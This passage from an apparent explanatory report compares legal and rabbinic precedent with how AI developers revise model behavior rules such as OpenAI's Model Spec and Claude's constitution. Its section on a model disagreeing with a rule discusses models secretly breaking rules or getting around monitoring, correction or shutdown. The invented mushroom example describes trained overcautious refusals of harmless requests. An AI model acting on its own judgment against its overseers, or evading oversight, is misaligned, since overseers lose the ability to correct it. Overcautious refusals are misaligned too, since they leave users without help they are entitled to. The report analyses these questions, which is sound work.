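People who relied on the old decision have limited protection in both systems. Gardiner promised to consider them, but an English court that overrules a decision normally applies the new rule to the case before it. For example, the railway that injured the boy had a House of Lords decision in its favor at the time of the accident. In 2018 the Supreme Court overruled a 2007 decision on interest, although neither side had asked it to, and companies reclaiming tax they should not have paid lost about £4–5 billion. The parties to the overruled case usually keep their original result.

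In Jewish law the original parties are most at risk from a mistaken ruling, because an error in explicit law cancels their judgment. Bleich writes that until the judgment is cancelled, a winner who keeps the money is not guilty of theft, even in the eyes of Heaven. If the error was in weighing opinions, the judge may have to compensate the loser, which English law does not require. Compensation is of little use in a marriage case like those Feinstein faced in 1947, where other rabbis may consider a remarried woman an adulteress.

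## How binding past decisions about AI behavior should be

Companies that build AI models also make rules, apply them to cases and later change their minds. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish a behavior specification, which states how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. Whenever a company trains a new model, it has to decide how much of what it decided for the old one still applies.

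### Four kinds of past decision

The most obvious kind of past decision is a clause in the specification, such as a ban on helping users build bombs. A clause affects the next model mainly through training. Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training to create practice material and rank possible responses, Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), by the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo, describes the original version of this method, called Constitutional AI. A second AI judges which of two answers from the model better follows the principles, and the company then trains the model on those judgments. If the company rewrites a principle, it can produce new judgments without paying people to grade thousands of answers again.

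The Model Spec uses worked examples to show how its clauses apply. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer provides the plan, and the bad one first asks the user to justify the business ethically. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company includes only a few of these examples and picks hard cases near the line between right and wrong answers.

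A graded case is an answer that a person or an AI has marked as better or worse than another during training. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes. The company can reuse the grades for the next model, but nobody can tell from the finished model what it learned from each case.

An earlier model's conduct has the least formal authority. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The newer model could then read what the old one had told the user. Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a model's own earlier messages carry no authority and must not affect how it interprets higher rules.

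Unintended behavior can still become the rule, much as a custom can in Jewish law. If training accidentally teaches a model to act against the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug, but may fix it by changing either the behavior or the document.

### How developers revise their rules

Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Most changes come from public feedback, problems that staff notice, new safety policies or new products. The company made at least five revisions in under fourteen months:

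| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | Put the rules that nobody can override in a separate top level; added principles for models that act on a user's behalf |
| October 27, 2025 | Expanded the guidance on mental health; added a section on supporting users' ties to other people |
| December 18, 2025 | Added principles for users under 18 |
| August 18, 2026 | Removed outdated guidance for older models; added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits |
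| October 29, 2026 | Reorganized the document around five values; dropped most of the detailed style rules |

Some rules compensated for weaknesses that later models no longer had. For example, the Model Spec advised earlier models to show their work before answering problems that required calculation. OpenAI says its current models learn to do this in training without the advice. OpenAI can delete such advice once models no longer need it, whereas a rabbinic decree may still need a greater court to repeal it after its reason has lapsed.

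OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution and to case law, and says published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit. It wants the document to evolve without becoming "an unstable moving target". But the company does not announce every revision, so someone who relies on a rule may have to compare versions to find out whether it has changed. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* tells readers to follow updates on OpenAI's website, and the company also publishes the versions on the code-sharing site GitHub.

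Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, compared the October 2026 version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism was that many of the new examples do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases, because several considerations already settle their answers. If he is right, those examples make poor precedents.

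OpenAI's account of the process mentions no further role for an example once the company has removed it. The company also tests older models for compliance with more recent policies, so an old model can lose points for following a rule that was correct when the company trained it.

Anthropic's current constitution dates from January 21, 2026, and replaced a document first published in 2023. Its lead authors were Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, but *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also lists "several Claude models" as authors. Anthropic describes it as a "living document", according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's Constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety*. Azar reports that the new version moved from rigid rules toward reasoning from principles, though it kept some absolute limits, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

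OpenAI says its document is primarily for humans, while Anthropic's 84-page constitution is written mainly for Claude, as Mor, Abend and colleagues explain in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Writing for Claude complicates revision, because a document that shapes a model's values probably also shapes how the model would judge an amendment. If Anthropic asks Claude whether to change a clause, that clause may have partly influenced the answer.

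### Governing by cases

General principles leave a lot open. A model that is supposed to be fair has to infer what fairness requires from how people use the word in its training text. Researchers at the University of Washington therefore proposed giving models decided cases as well.

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build a collection of such cases, using legal advice as an example. The researchers started with 33 questions, many from an online forum. One came from the owner of a mobile game company who sold user data and wanted a legal strategy. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of AI response would be appropriate, from a refusal to a detailed answer, and what facts would change their minds. Their views on the game company question depended on whether children played the games and which states the company operated in. A language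 model then wrote variations of each question by changing such facts, and the researchers planned to have members of the public rate possible responses.

Building the collection does not depend on any particular model, so a company could carry the cases over to the next one. People could still read each case, unlike a grade that has been trained into a model's weights.

In *Case Law Grounding* (2025, first posted in 2023), two members of the team, Chen and Zhang, tested whether precedents improve decisions. One task was deciding whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was rating how toxic social media posts were from the point of view of two groups of people who had seen such posts before. The study had 95 human participants, and the researchers also ran it with language models.

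Some participants worked from written guidelines. Others saw up to 15 similar past cases and marked which ones were true precedents for the new case, and the system then took its decision from those. In four of the five groups, precedents beat guidelines by 16 to 23 percentage points with people and by 21 to 33 points with language models. The exception was a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents helped less there because its moderators tolerate ambiguous posts.

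The researchers also asked the people who reviewed the precedents to make their own final decisions, which did not have to follow the cases they had marked. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these decisions were not significantly better than decisions made from guidelines, so most of the benefit seems to have come from making the precedents binding.

This is good evidence that binding precedents make decisions more consistent with a group's existing practice. But Chen and Zhang counted a decision as accurate if it matched what the group had already decided, so their study could not show whether the group had been right. They also drew the precedents and the new cases at random from the same data. They acknowledge that communities' norms change, but their design could not test what happens when a community applies old precedents after its norms have changed.

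### Caputo on precedent

Caputo argues that judging and AI alignment, the effort to make AI follow human values, have the same structure. A judge extends the pattern of earlier cases to a new one, and a model extends the patterns in its training data. Several answers may fit the earlier cases or data equally well, so both need some way to choose among them.

Caputo builds on three legal philosophers, including H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin. Hart thought a rule has a clear core and vague edges, and that decisions about cases at the edges gradually fill in its meaning. Dworkin thought a judge should first discard interpretations that do not fit the most important precedents, then choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo compares Dworkin's first step to a model's initial training on a large amount of text, and the second to its later training on a constitution.

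Cass Sunstein argued that people who disagree about principles can still agree on the result of a particular case, and that law grows by analogy from such agreements. Case repositories apply this idea to AI, but they inherit a problem that Sunstein recognized. Any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so a list of past decisions does not show a model which similarities matter. The Washington team asked experts to identify them. Caputo objects that this leaves out everyone else's view of what matters.

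He would combine the two methods. Members of the public would choose principles, and a model would generate difficult cases for each one. People would then decide the cases and explain their answers, and models would reason from those decisions as "fixed points". If people who had chosen different principles agreed on a case, a model could rely on their answer without settling which principle was right.

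It is less clear how fixed the points should be. Caputo says a model would have to account for how the law changes and when it should. His example is the American test for when the government may restrict speech, which the Supreme Court changed from "clear and present danger" to "imminent lawless action". He thinks the change itself is evidence of which features of a case matter. He also notes that Sunstein once listed *Roe v. Wade* among the law's fixed points. But Caputo does not offer a detailed test for when a fixed point should be abandoned, and a company revising its rules needs that most.

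In a footnote to the essay, Caputo suggests that a softer kind of precedent might be worth exploring for AI. Under jurisprudence constante, a doctrine from civil-law countries, a single decision does not bind later courts, but a long series of similar decisions can. Mark Washofsky gives a similar account of Jewish law, in which many rulings together constrain a judge more than any one of them does.

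When Caputo first wrote the essay in 2024, the Washington researchers had not yet used their cases to train a model, though they meant to. He has since begun working with them.

### Arguments for and against binding precedent

The best argument for holding a company to its past decisions is that people can then tell a deliberate change from an accident. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced one model's thinking time at two settings and unintentionally reduced it at a third. It restored the third setting in February. Without a record of the company's earlier decisions, nobody could have called the third reduction a mistake.

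Precedents can also help a company detect gradual drift in a model's behavior. OpenAI says it made one model more conversational in January 2026 and more "measured and grounded" in February. Each update may have been an improvement, but a company that compares each version only with the previous one can miss the total change. It could measure that change by testing every version on the same set of old cases.

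Users and businesses also rely on how a model behaves. OpenAI announced in late January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT about two weeks later. It gave 90 days' notice for another model, o3. It kept both models available, at least temporarily, to businesses that build software on them. That distinction makes sense because a business may have tested its product against one model's exact behavior. But reliance is mainly a reason to give people notice and time to adjust, and it rarely justifies keeping a bad rule forever.

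But binding precedents also preserve mistakes. Graders misread questions and share the prejudices of their time. Caputo worries that models already reproduce the majority view in their training data, and a collection of majority decisions could make this worse. Rules written for weak models can also hold back strong ones, as the advice about showing work might have done. A mistaken precedent does more damage in AI than in a court, because every copy of the model applies it at once.

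These arguments support binding a company to a procedure more than to its past decisions. Before changing a rule, it should find out why it made the rule, announce the change and give people time to adjust. If it has taken these steps and still thinks the rule is wrong, consistency alone is a weak reason to keep it.

### When a model disagrees with a rule

A model that departs from a rule on its own judgment is in a different position from a company that revises one. The 2025 Model Spec leaves some room for interpretation. It tells the model to follow the intent of an instruction as well as its wording, and to disregard an instruction it suspects is a mistake. But the model must above all follow the Model Spec itself, and it should do nothing if two of the highest rules conflict. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that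 goal on their own.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, asks for more judgment in situations that instructions do not cover. The revision also added a section on human oversight. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that models should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the rules and sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the model within them.

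There are good reasons for this difference. A company can run tests, consult outsiders and reverse a change that goes badly. A model usually sees one conversation, often with someone who wants it to make an exception. Its argument against a rule may be excellent, but the people supervising it cannot easily tell whether the argument came from good reasoning, a clever user's manipulation or a flaw in training.

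Under the Sanhedrin's rule, dissenting scholars could teach their view but not tell people to act on it. This is a useful comparison, though neither company makes it. A model could likewise say that it thinks a rule is mistaken and explain why, while continuing to follow it. If the rule required something seriously wrong, the model could openly refuse to take part, which is easier to supervise than secretly breaking the rule. Asher ben Jehiel let a judge reject an earlier ruling if he could persuade his contemporaries. The equivalent for a model is to persuade the people who can change the rule.

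### An invented example: the mushroom rule

Caputo's essay is about precedent in the common law. The application of Jewish law below is this report's own analysis, and the company and its rule are invented.

Suppose in 2024 a company told its model never to say whether a wild mushroom in a photograph was safe to eat, because models often confused edible species with deadly ones. The company included an example in which a user sends a picture of a chanterelle and the model advises him to show it to a local expert. Graders rewarded refusals so consistently that the model would not even name a mushroom for someone who was just curious. By 2026, a new model can identify mushrooms from photographs as well as specialists.

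The clause is a decree, and its reason seems to have lapsed. Under Rav Joseph's principle, it still binds until someone votes to end it. The Tosafists might answer that the clause only ever covered models that confuse species. But Nissim of Gerona's test counts against that answer, because the company wrote the clause for a model that did make these mistakes. So the new model should keep refusing until the company changes the clause. The company should check whether the reason has completely lapsed. For instance, a photograph may not show the base of the stem, and some deadly species are hard to recognize without it.

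Suppose the company learns that its 2024 tests used mislabeled photographs and that the old model had been accurate. Michael Abraham would say that a law based on such an error is void and needs no repeal. It would be dangerous for a model to apply that principle by itself, because it normally can't check the tests, and any user who wants an answer could claim that they were wrong. So the company should still formally repeal the clause.

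The refusal to name mushrooms for curious people is closer to a custom, since the clause never required it. On Asher's view, how the company should treat the practice depends on what the graders thought. If they believed that the clause forbade naming mushrooms, the practice is a mistaken custom and the company can drop it. If they knew that naming was allowed and wanted an extra margin of safety, the company should treat the practice as a deliberate safeguard and find out what worried them, which is possible only if someone wrote down their reasons.

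Individual grades can be wrong too. A grader who rewarded an answer calling a mushroom safe to eat contradicted the clause. That is an error in explicit law, so his grade is void. If the clause does not say whether the model may list poisonous look-alikes, and one grader marks an answer down for listing them when most graders allow it, he has erred in weighing opinions. In Jewish law such a ruling may stand, partly because money has already changed hands. Nobody has a similar stake in a grade, so the company can correct this one as well.

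In 2026 the company writes a new example in which the model names the chanterelle and describes its look-alikes. By Joseph Colon's reasoning, the new example should prevail if its writers knew the old one and the reason for it. But they may never have seen a report of a poisoning that led to the original rule. That report would then be like the forgotten responsum in Isserles' gloss, and the company would have to reconsider.

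Rava advised neither tearing up a doubtful ruling nor learning from it. The company could treat an old grade that looks wrong but has no recorded reason in a similar way, by taking the case out of training but keeping it as a test. If the new model answers it differently, a person can decide which answer is better. The model would then no longer learn from an old mistake, but the company would still notice changes in the model's behavior.

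### Where the analogy fails

When a rabbi rejects Asher's opinion, Asher's book survives, and a later rabbi can read it and agree with it. The Mishnah recorded rejected opinions partly for this purpose. But if a company trains a new model without some of the old cases, the behavior earlier models learned from them may disappear even though nobody decided it was wrong.

Conversely, a company may delete a clause but leave thousands of grades based on it in the training data, so the next model keeps following the deleted rule. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the document and that models sometimes learn something other than what the company intended. A change log therefore records changes to the rules but is an imperfect guide to changes in behavior. To detect an erased precedent, a company would have to test new models against old decisions.

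Jewish law also has many judges, so rabbis in different towns can rule differently on the same question, and later scholars can compare their arguments and see how the rulings worked out. When a company replaces its model everywhere at once, the old answer is no longer in use alongside the new one. Other companies' models provide some variety, but they aren't governed by one shared body of law.

The largest difference is that no community of equals has accepted the Model Spec or Claude's constitution, whereas Joseph Caro and Michael Abraham based the Talmud's authority on acceptance. Companies do ask the public for suggestions. In a 2023 experiment that Caputo describes, Anthropic collected principles from about a thousand people and reduced them to a public constitution of 75, which overlapped by about half with the company's own. A model trained on it performed as well as the original and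 showed less bias, but Claude was still using the company's own constitution when the experiment became public. Caputo objects that the majority's principles would govern even for people who strongly disagreed with them.

The Claude models that contributed to the 2026 constitution do not fill this gap, because a model's agreement is weak evidence that a rule is fair if the company that wrote the rule also trained the model. A rabbi, by contrast, can study the same texts as his predecessors and reach a conclusion they would have hated.

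The Talmud could bind people even where it might be mistaken because they had accepted it. Without such acceptance, an AI company still has formal authority over its own models and may know more than its users. But it cannot claim that users agreed in advance to live with its mistakes, so it owes them a reason for each rule and a realistic way to get a bad one changed.
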